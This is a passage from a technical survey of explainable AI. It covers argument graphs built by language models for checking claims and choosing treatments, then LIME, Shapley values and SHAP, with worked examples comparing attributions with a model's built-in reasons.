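Someone has to supply the arguments and their starting strengths. Freedman and colleagues, who presented their work at the AAAI conference in 2025, use a language model for both. Their *argumentative language models* judge whether a claim is true in four steps:

1. The program asks the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument.
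2. In a deeper version, the program does the same for each of those two arguments. This gives a graph of up to seven arguments, including the claim.
3. For each argument, the program asks the model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case. The answer becomes the argument's starting strength. The claim itself starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's confidence that it is true.
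4. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength. The verdict is "true" if this is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

Ng and colleagues treat exactly 0.5 as true, so the tied debate about milk would count as true in their system and false in the other.

Freedman and colleagues discuss the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. Using the model Mixtral, their system produced a supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, with a strength of 0.85, and an attacking argument, about the lack of precise historical records, with a strength of 0.70. The claim's final strength was 0.75, so the system judged it true. From a neutral start, these arguments would have raised the claim only to 0.575, which implies that the model had given the claim itself a starting strength of about 0.71.

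In another case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because a fallacious argument against it had a strength of 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 corrected the verdict. Such changes have a predictable direction of effect, unlike objections typed into a chatbot. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding or strengthening an argument for a claim cannot lower the claim's final strength, and adding or strengthening one against it cannot raise it.

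The guarantee covers only the direction of a change, which may be too small to alter the verdict. A mistaken user can also overturn a correct verdict.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application for this kind of dispute. Users can change an argument's strength with a slider, add supporting and attacking arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The application generates at most two levels of arguments below the claim to avoid overloading users.

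### How much the arguments contribute

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim deals with common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of inference, and MedClaim is based on questions from medical board exams. They ran seven models on all three sets: Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma, Gemma 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini. They also ran GPT-4o on MedClaim.

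The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for three of the models. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons step by step before it answers. With "confidence only", the model gives its confidence in the claim, and the program counts anything above 50% as "true". The methods in the last two columns use one argument on each side.

| Claims and model | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Confidence only | Arguments, neutral start | Arguments, start at model's confidence |
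|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim, Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 77 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim, Mixtral | 68 | 64 | 67 | 62 | 68 |
| StrategyClaim, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim, Mixtral | 60 | 61 | 62 | 59 | 61 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

When the claim's starting score is the model's confidence, the method does about as well as direct answers and chain-of-thought. When the starting score is 0.5, so that the result depends only on the arguments, accuracy is lower in every row. For GPT-4o, it is 11 points lower than with direct answers.

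Across all 22 combinations of model and data set, adding one argument on each side (last column) raised or lowered accuracy by at most four points compared with "confidence only". Much of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the model's confidence in the claim, which the arguments in the graph do not explain.

When the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends heavily on how the program obtains the arguments' strengths. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares asking the model directly with three statistical methods that generate several outputs and measure how well they agree. With Gemma 2 on StrategyClaim, asking directly gave correct verdicts 66% of the time, compared with 46% to 53% for the other methods. In all 36 settings, asking directly was either the best method or not significantly worse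 than the best. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues caution that the models were relatively small and that they ran each experiment only once.

A test from November 2026 was less favourable to the original method of Freedman and colleagues. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without its reasoning mode, to predict the outcomes of debates, court cases and other discussions. The model's direct answers were right 74.4% of the time. The original method, with a neutral start, was right 65.7% of the time with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two.

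Han and colleagues then adapted the method to debates. In their version, the model writes arguments from each actual speaker's viewpoint, every link has its own weight, and a second model supplies the claim's starting strength. This version was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the second model alone. The arguments helped most when the second model was unsure. When it was at least 80% confident, they corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones.

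The formal rule was useful. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash determined the outcome without the rule, using the same graph with all its strengths and weights, it was right only 75.1% of the time.

### ArgEval: building the arguments once

When a user corrects one of these graphs, the correction affects only that case's verdict. The next case gets a new graph, which may repeat the mistake. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) propose building general graphs once and reusing them for every case. A correction then also applies to future cases, which they call global contestability.

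ArgEval was tried on the choice of treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first lists the possible treatments from four clinical guidelines. For each treatment, it writes general arguments for and against, scores them, and specifies when each one applies. For example, an argument against a treatment might apply only to patients whose performance score, a measure of how well they manage daily life, is below 50.

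For a new patient, the language model only has to extract the relevant facts from the case description. The program removes the arguments that do not apply, and DF-QuAD turns the rest into a score for each treatment.

Dejl and colleagues tested nine treatments on 360 invented patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five performance scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An oncologist helped them write rules that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended for each patient. They compared ArgEval with direct scoring by the language model and with a method that writes new arguments for every patient and treatment. The table shows how often the scores matched the labels and how many tokens, or pieces of text, the models read and wrote. The ranges cover different versions of each method.

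| Model and method | Labels matched | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, direct scoring | 87.8% | 17.0 | 6.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b, new arguments each time | 84.3–86.8% | 80.4–96.0 | 19.9–22.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 1.2–4.5 | 0.6–2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, direct scoring | 86.3% | 17.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, new arguments each time | 82.2–86.2% | 78.1–96.1 | 21.7–25.8 |
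| Qwen3-30B, ArgEval | 62.8–88.2% | 0.9–3.0 | 0.6–1.7 |

The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2% of the labels, slightly more than any other method. It used 2.65 million input tokens and 1.38 million output tokens. These totals include building the general graphs but not the initial list of treatments, which all the methods shared.

However, ArgEval's results varied widely between versions, probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. Versions where the language model also gave each treatment its own starting strength did especially badly. Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high general score can still be wrong for a particular patient.

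The measure is also lenient because its score ranges overlap. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three labels. A treatment with a neutral starting score receives 0.5 when none of its arguments apply.

To demonstrate global contestability, Dejl and colleagues took a version of the program that matched 80% of the labels and corrected its output for one patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a more suitable chemotherapy drug. They slightly adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts that the program extracts, so that it would count a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, as a reason against surgery. After these changes, the share of matching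 labels across all 360 patients rose to 87.8%.

A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, which helps explain why correcting one case had such a large effect. A mistaken correction could have an equally widespread effect.

Tests on mid-sized models like these two do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Stronger models might write better arguments and score them more accurately, but their direct answers would also be harder to improve on.

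### Are these explanations faithful by definition?

Yin and colleagues write that explanations drawn from such systems are "by definition faithful". This is true of the last step, which calculates the verdict from the graph using arithmetic that anyone can repeat. Changing an argument's strength changes the result by exactly the amount the rule gives. Ng and colleagues make the narrower claim that the prediction is faithful to the generated arguments.

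The definition does not cover how the graph was produced. Freedman and colleagues' program requests an argument on each side, so an attacker may be there only because the program requested one. Nothing explains why the language model chose that argument over another, or why it gave a strength of 0.85 instead of 0.6. As *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) notes, the framework requires starting strengths between 0 and 1, but an assessor has to supply the values. A model that was already likely to give one answer could score the arguments to support it, and users could not tell this from the graph.

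Suppose a model gives a claim a starting strength of 0.9 and then writes two equally strong arguments, one for the claim and one against it. The arguments cancel out, and the verdict is "true" only because the model was initially 90% confident. The graph shows this correctly, but it gives the user no reason to believe the claim.

Evidence also suggests that language models assess arguments poorly. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that even the best models tested have substantial room for improvement in assessing argument quality. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models' ratings of arguments were less consistent with the models' stated opinions than people's ratings were with their own.

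An argument graph explains a verdict only if the system used the graph to reach it. In the Kepler example, direct questioning and chain-of-thought both produced the answer "false", while the graph led to "true", so the graph cannot explain the direct answer. Čyras and colleagues distinguish systems that reason with arguments from those for which researchers construct an argument graph afterwards, sometimes only as an approximation. Yin and colleagues' claim applies to systems that reason with arguments. Even in these systems, the graph alone may not determine the final answer. In *ARGORA* (2026), a language model that has not seen the graph gives its own verdict, which can override the graph's.

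Still, the graph exposes more of the decision than a language model's explanation of its own answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates this explanation without access to information about how it made the prediction. Specialists can also check reusable graphs, such as ArgEval's, before anyone relies on them. An oncologist could review nine general graphs and replace any strength that seemed unjustified, but could hardly do the same for a new graph for every patient and treatment.

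## Feature attribution after training: LIME and Shapley values

The classifiers described so far build their reasons into the prediction. Many practitioners instead train whichever model predicts best and then explain its outputs with a second method that works on any model. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends first choosing the best model, judged by how realistic its probabilities are and how useful it is for decisions, and then interpreting it with SHAP or LIME.

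### The case for explaining any model

In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that insisting on readable models sacrifices too much accuracy. For example, a model that judges whether a sentence is positive has to handle negation and a huge vocabulary, and they doubt that any short list of rules or additive model could do this accurately. Images and sound are even harder to handle with a readable model. A model-agnostic method avoids the problem by treating the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording the outputs.

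Separating the two also allows different explanations for different people. Someone who wants to know which part of an image led to a prediction may care only about positive evidence, while someone debugging the classifier may also need the negative evidence. People also differ in how much detail they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050.

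Their other arguments are practical. Many models represent words as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but a separate method can still explain a prediction in words. A company can replace its model without teaching its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare two very different models using the same format for explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a black box may be unacceptable where the law or ethics requires exact explanations, and that a readable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate. Their position is closer to Rudin's than the papers' titles suggest, since Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes decisions. They disagree mainly about how often an equally accurate readable model exists.

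### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* on the premise that a complicated model may behave simply near a single input. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. Sneezing and a headache are evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue is evidence against it.

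The method has five steps:

1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing components at random. "I hate this movie" might become "I hate movie" or "I this movie". In an image, LIME turns the removed patches grey.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the class in question.
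4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few components to the results. A component with a positive weight is a reason for the class, and one with a negative weight is a reason against it.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's probability for copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's estimate of it. The closeness weight π(z) equals exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the standard version it is infinite if g uses more than K components, so K is the maximum length of the explanation.

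Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". The invented numbers below show how that can happen. For simplicity, every copy keeps the words "This is".

| Copy | Classifier's probability of "positive" | Closeness weight | LIME's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is not bad | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
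| This is not | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| This is bad | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| This is | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The best linear fit is 0.15 + 0.43 for "not" + 0.13 for "bad". "Bad" counts as a reason for "positive" because removing it from the full sentence halves the probability. The fit is approximate, since the three numbers add up to 0.71 instead of 0.80. The fit also depends on σ. If all four copies counted equally, "bad" would have a weight of −0.05 and become a reason against.

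The user therefore has to choose:

- the components and what replaces a removed one
- the distance measure and σ
- the number of copies
- the maximum number of components in the explanation

Some model behaviour cannot be explained with any setting. For example, a list of present and absent patches cannot express that a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

LIME can still expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post contained words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

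Users can test such an explanation by removing the words and running the classifier again. *LIME* (2016), a blog post by one of the developers, does this with a similar classifier that gave a text a 57% probability of being about atheism. The weights of "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. The actual result was close to that.

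### Shapley values and the "1 OR 1" problem

A simpler method would change one feature at a time and check whether the prediction changes. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the expression "1 OR 1" to show why this fails. The expression equals 1 because OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1. If either input alone is hidden, the result is still certain to be 1, so the method assigns no contribution to either input, although together they determine the answer.

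Their solution is to consider every set of features, including the empty one. The value of a set, v(S), is the average prediction when only the features in S are known, minus the average prediction when none are. If both inputs are unknown, three of the four possible combinations give 1, so the average prediction is 3/4. Knowing either input, or both, raises it to 1.

| Known inputs | Average prediction | Value of the set |
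|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3/4 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1/4 |
| Second only | 1 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 |

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings. Each member's share is the average of what that member adds over all the orders in which the members could join. In "1 OR 1", the input that joins first adds 1/4, and the other adds nothing. Each input is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/8. The two shares add up to 1/4, which is the difference between the prediction and its average.

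For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction before the difference is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify this rule with four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies:

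- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the full set.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if two games are added together, so are the shares. The explanation of a model that sums many decision trees is therefore the sum of the trees' explanations.

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a total among the features once v is known. The analyst still has to define v by choosing how to compute the model's output when some feature values are unknown.

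Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so exact calculation soon takes too long. Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate the shares by sampling. To estimate income's share of the prediction for a loan applicant, their program picks a random order of the features and generates a second applicant with random values. It copies the real applicant's values to the second applicant for every feature before income in the order. It then runs the model twice, once with the second applicant's income and once with the real applicant's, and records the difference between the two outputs. The average of many such differences approaches the Shapley value.

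They used the method to explain a random forest's prediction that a patient's breast cancer would not recur. The main reason for the prediction was that few lymph nodes contained cancer. The only significant reason against it was that the cancerous nodes made up a high proportion of those the surgeons had removed.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows that LIME, three earlier Shapley methods and two methods for neural networks all produce the same kind of explanation, a base value plus one score for each feature. The paper states three properties that such an explanation should have. The base value and the scores should add up exactly to the model's output. Missing features should get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, that feature's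 score should not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties, so Lundberg and Lee proposed them as a common standard called SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations".

They also found a way to calculate Shapley values with LIME's regression. The standard settings of LIME do not give Shapley values, but a different weighting of the copies does. In this version, Kernel SHAP, the original input and the copy with everything removed have infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the classifier exactly at both. For "This is not bad", the result is

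0.60 (base) + 0.25 ("not") − 0.05 ("bad") = 0.80

LIME gave "bad" a weight of +0.13. Both calculations are correct. Adding "bad" lowers the probability by 0.50 when the text is "This is" and raises it by 0.40 when the text is "This is not". The results differ because the Shapley value is the average of these two effects, while LIME gave more weight to copies that resemble the full sentence.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) later applied the same three properties to models made of many decision trees.

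SHAP's standard chart for one prediction is the waterfall plot. According to the *waterfall plot* guide, the chart starts at the bottom with the model's average output over a background data set. Each row then adds one feature, with a red bar if the feature raises the output and a blue bar if it lowers it, until the total reaches the prediction. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for training tree models, the bars are in log-odds by default. The chart has at most ten rows by default, and the last row combines the smallest contributions.

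The bars measure each feature against the background average rather than the decision threshold, so a different comparison group will generally give different reasons, as with the lender's scorecard.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

There are two common ways to handle features treated as unknown. One fills them in with values from the background data, regardless of the known features, which breaks the correlations among features and gives "interventional" Shapley values. The other uses only values that are plausible given the known features, which keeps the correlations and gives "observational" Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree in general only if the features are independent.

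Suppose again that a hospital records a symptom on both a nurse's form and a doctor's form, and that the model uses only the nurse's. If the symptom raises the score by 1 above the average, interventional values give the nurse's form 1 and the doctor's form 0. Observational values give each form 0.5, because either form is enough to predict the score.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in real health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with the features the model used.

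They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. For a model that predicted loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, since resetting a feature that the model ignores cannot change its output. For the same reason, interventional values suit a lender that must name the factors it actually scored.

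A second test used simulated patient responses to a drug, in which 40 of 1,000 genes determined the outcome. Observational Shapley values found more of the 40, because the model had relied on some genes and ignored others that carried similar information. A biologist looking for genes to study would want to see both kinds of gene.

Breaking correlations between features means testing the model on inputs that could not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a data set whose third feature is the product of the first two. If a case has the values 2, 3 and 6, replacing only the 3 with −1 produces a combination that never occurs in the data. The model's output for that combination is an extrapolation, but it still affects the scores.

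### Gradients for neural networks

For a neural network, software can quickly compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly. But the gradient alone can be misleading. Suppose a network's score rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the entire score comes from that input.

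Integrated Gradients solves this by moving in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input:

score of feature i = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient for i along the line

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise. With several inputs, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

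DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards through the network, dividing the output among the units of each layer until they reach the inputs. Grad-CAM uses gradients to draw a heat map over an image. These methods also require choices, and Sarpong and Commey's survey traces many differences among attribution methods to five such choices: how to represent a missing feature, what baseline to compare the input with, which path to follow between the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a network.

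### What a signed score asserts

People can easily overinterpret a positive score, which means only that this feature's value raised this model's output for this class, given the chosen method and reference.

A feature can have a positive Shapley value even when removing it would raise the output. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, averaged over the two orders, is +1. But curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5.

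A score of zero does not prove that the model ignored the feature. If the classifier in the earlier example had given "This is" a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.60, the two effects of "bad" would have been −0.40 and +0.40, which average to a Shapley value of zero. *Null importance* (2026) adds that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how the user defines the value of a set of features.

As with vaccination in Lipton's flu model, the sign of a score also doesn't show what causes what. A high blood sugar reading is less alarming just after a large meal, so a good model may treat a recent meal as a reason against diabetes. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses the term "suppressor" for a feature that gets a negative score in this way.

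The same caution applies to medical findings. One study used SHAP on a model that predicts gangrene of the gallbladder and found that low potassium or sodium was an important predictor. Low levels were present in 87.7% of patients with gangrene and 48.1% of the others. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* warns against calling this a newly discovered risk factor, because it might reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment or the timing of the blood test.

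Finally, a score does not show that the model is right. Štrumbelj and Kononenko deliberately let a neural network memorise random data, and their method explained the patterns it had memorised. SHAP's guide gives a less extreme example, a model that predicts whether people earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowered the predicted chance. The guide says that explaining this would require looking more closely at the data and training the model more carefully.

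### Use in 2025 and 2026

SHAP is now far more common than LIME in some fields. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review of health studies, found that 22 of them, about a third, used an explanation method. Of these, 21 used SHAP and one used LIME. The number of such studies rose markedly in 2025.

Many medical studies still use no explanation method. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 40 of 213 studies used one, most often Grad-CAM, SHAP or LIME. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 16 of 169 studies did, and cautioned that using such a method does not make the explanations stable or useful to doctors.

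Financial firms use these methods more widely. In a survey of 118 firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 81% of those using AI had some method of explanation, and 64% used Shapley values. The most common models were gradient-boosted trees, which are often too large to read directly.

Commercial software now includes the charts too. *Force plots*, from the data platform Snowflake, describes a version with the same red and blue scheme. By default, it hides every feature that accounts for less than 5% of the total.

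Researchers have also applied Shapley values to data other than tables of features. *TRACE* (2026) uses them for models that answer yes-or-no questions about audio recordings, dividing the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores among short segments of the recording. When the models were asked whether a sound occurred and it did, the part of the recording containing it had a net score of +0.420 if they correctly answered "yes" and +0.098 if they wrongly answered "no". The sound therefore counted towards "yes" on balance even when the models answered incorrectly.

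*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to features inside a language model instead of to its input, and finds that the SHAP rankings often do not match the features' measured effects.

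## When an attribution equals a built-in reason, and when it does not

A built-in explanation and a post-hoc attribution can produce the same kind of chart, a column of positive and negative bars that add up to the model's score. The bars are guaranteed to match if the model adds up one term per feature on the scale that the chart uses, the attribution breaks the correlations among features, and both charts start from the same baseline. Otherwise, a feature's bar can differ in size or even sign between the two charts, and both can still be correct because a positive bar means something different in each.

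| Bar | What a positive value means | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | The finding is more common in this class than in the alternative | Prior log-odds |
| Centred term of an additive model | This value adds more to the score than the average case's value does | Average score |
| LIME weight | Near this input, removing the component tends to lower the output | Estimated output without the listed components |
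| Shapley value, correlations broken | Replacing other cases' values with this one raises the output, on average over all orders | Average output |
| Shapley value, correlations kept | Learning this value raises the expected output, on average over all orders | Average output |

### Agreement for additive models

Suppose a model's log-odds are a constant plus one term per feature, f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). To calculate Shapley values with correlations broken, we start with background values for every feature and switch to the actual values one at a time. Switching feature i replaces the average of its term with its actual term and leaves the other terms alone. The change is the same in every order, so averaging over the orders makes no difference:

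Shapley value of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ

The proof works even if the features are correlated, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Chen and colleagues note that for a linear model, the formula becomes the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

The curves of an explainable boosting machine average zero by convention, so if the model has no terms for pairs of features, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, checked this by running Kernel SHAP on an additive model. Kernel SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs, but its values for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve.

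If a feature's term does not average zero, its Shapley value differs from the built-in reason by a constant, the term's average. In the sausage review, the built-in reasons for "positive" were 1.2 for a positive word and 0.5 for "hot sausages". Suppose 60% of reviews contain a positive word and 1% mention hot sausages. The first term then averages 0.72, so its Shapley value is 0.48, while the value for "hot sausages" stays at about 0.50. The values differ because built-in reasons are relative to a review that matches no patterns, while Shapley values are relative to the average review. A review without a positive word would get a Shapley value of −0.72 for the absence, but the absence would not appear in the built-in list.

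Alvarez-Melis and colleagues describe a similar equivalence between weight of evidence and logistic regression. Logistic regression does not model how common each feature value is in each class, so dividing the total weight among the features requires an assumption. If the constant equals the prior log-odds and the coefficients do not model interactions, each feature's weight of evidence is its coefficient times its value. LIME would give the same values if it fitted the log-odds without a penalty and used an unlimited number of altered copies of the input.

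This way of dividing the total treats a value of zero as no evidence either way, which is awkward for a feature such as age. With a coefficient of 0.05, age would add 3 to the log-odds of a 60-year-old and 2 to those of a 40-year-old, so it would count as a reason for high risk for both people. Their Shapley values, measured from an average age of 50, would be +0.5 and −0.5.

### The same model in probabilities

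A model that is additive in log-odds is generally not additive in probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of a disease are 0 for a patient with no symptoms, each of two symptoms adds 2, and half of all patients have each symptom, independently of the other. In log-odds, the first symptom has a Shapley value of 2 − 1 = +1 for every patient who has it. In probabilities, its value is 8.6 percentage points for a patient who also has the second symptom and 15.5 points for one who does not. The value is smaller when both symptoms are present because the second symptom has already pushed the probability towards 100%, so the first can raise it less.

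The sign of a Shapley value can also change between the log-odds and probability scales. Suppose a model with a single feature assigns log-odds of −6 in 10% of cases, 0 in 45% and 1 in 45%. The average is −0.15, so a case with log-odds of 0 has a Shapley value of +0.15. Its probability is 50%, but the average probability is 55.4%, because the very low scores pull down the average log-odds much more than the average probability. On the probability scale, the same feature value therefore has a Shapley value of −5.4 percentage points.

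A built-in chart and an attribution must be on the same scale before they can be compared. A standard LIME explanation fits a straight-line formula to probabilities, while the terms of a logistic regression add up to log-odds, so the two will generally differ because of scale alone.

### Two drugs that clash

Interactions cause a deeper disagreement. Suppose a model predicts recovery from two drugs, each of which helps on its own but not in combination with the other:

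score = x₁ + x₂ − 3·x₁·x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is defined the same way for drug B. The score is 0 with neither drug, 1 with only one and −1 with both. Half of all patients take each drug, independently of the other.

For a patient who takes both drugs, the formula gives two reasons for recovery (+1 for drug A and +1 for drug B) and one against (−3 for the combination).

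The Shapley values start from the average score of 0.25. If we know only that the patient takes drug A, the average score is 0, because half of such patients score 1 and half score −1. Drug A therefore subtracts 0.25 if it is added first. If it is added second, it lowers the average from 0 to −1. Its Shapley value is the average of −0.25 and −1, which is −0.625, and drug B has the same value by symmetry. The attribution therefore shows two reasons against recovery, although the classifier has two reasons for it and one against.

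Part of the change arises because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify equal shares by arguing that the interaction would not exist without all of those features. In their "1 OR 1" example, the interaction is −1/4, because the two inputs together add 1/4, the same amount that either adds alone.

Splitting the −3 equally between the drugs explains only part of the change. Each drug's share is −1.5, which added to +1 gives −0.5 instead of −0.625. The remaining −0.125 comes from the starting point.

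### Centred terms

The same model can also be written as

score = 0.25 − 0.5·(x₁ − 0.5) − 0.5·(x₂ − 0.5) − 3·(x₁ − 0.5)·(x₂ − 0.5)

Multiplying this out gives the original formula, so the score is the same however the reasons are stated. The terms in this version are centred, so each averages zero over the patients, and the term for the pair also averages zero when either drug is held fixed. For the patient who takes both drugs, the separate terms are now −0.25 each and the term for the pair is −0.75.

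| Method | Start | Drug A | Drug B | Combination | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms as first written | 0 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Centred terms | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Shapley values, compared with neither drug | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | | −1 |
| Shapley values, compared with the average | 0.25 | −0.625 | −0.625 | | −1 |

The +1 for drug A is its effect on someone who does not take drug B. The centred term reflects its average effect, which is negative because half of the patients would gain 1 from taking drug A and the other half, who already take drug B, would lose 2.

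The transparent model also produces the negative signs if its owner centres the terms, so they are not an error that the attribution introduced. Nothing in the model determines whether to centre the terms. Bordt and von Luxburg prove a one-to-one correspondence between ways of writing a model as a sum of such terms and ways of defining the value of a set of features. A transparent model with interactions therefore needs a convention for stating its reasons, just as Shapley values do. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) warns that without a convention, terms learned from data are unstable and can mislead, so it adopts centring.

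Centred terms depend on the population as well as the model. If only 10% of patients took each drug, the average score would be 0.17, and the centred terms for the same patient would be +0.63, +0.63 and −2.43. Each drug would again be a reason for recovery, because few people would take the other one.

Centring is harder when features are correlated. A common rule requires each term to be uncorrelated with any function of only some of its features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit building blocks for terms that meet this rule when the features are continuous and every combination of values within fixed limits can occur. That condition excludes exact copies of a feature. Dividing each term equally among its features gives the usual Shapley values if the features are independent, but not in general.

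### What equal shares hide

Separate terms for interactions contain information that Shapley values lose. For a patient who takes both drugs, the model of clashing drugs and the additive model 1.5 − 1.25·x₁ − 1.25·x₂ both give a starting point of 0.25, a Shapley value of −0.625 for each drug and a score of −1. The two charts are identical, even though the models give different scores to all other patients.

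| Drugs taken | Score, clashing drugs | Score, additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −1 | −1 |
| One | 1 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 |

Stopping one drug would raise the patient's score the most under one model, while stopping both would raise it the most under the other. A doctor could not tell from the chart which case applies.

Bordt and von Luxburg propose adding bars for groups of features, up to a size the user sets. If the user allows pairs, the chart for the clashing drugs shows the centred terms, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.75. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that such a chart recovers a model's centred terms whenever the maximum group size is at least as large as the model's largest interaction.

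Interactions among many features are hard to measure as well as to interpret. In a test with a checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-feature interaction precisely with enough samples. They could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the method also reported interactions among fewer features that did not exist.

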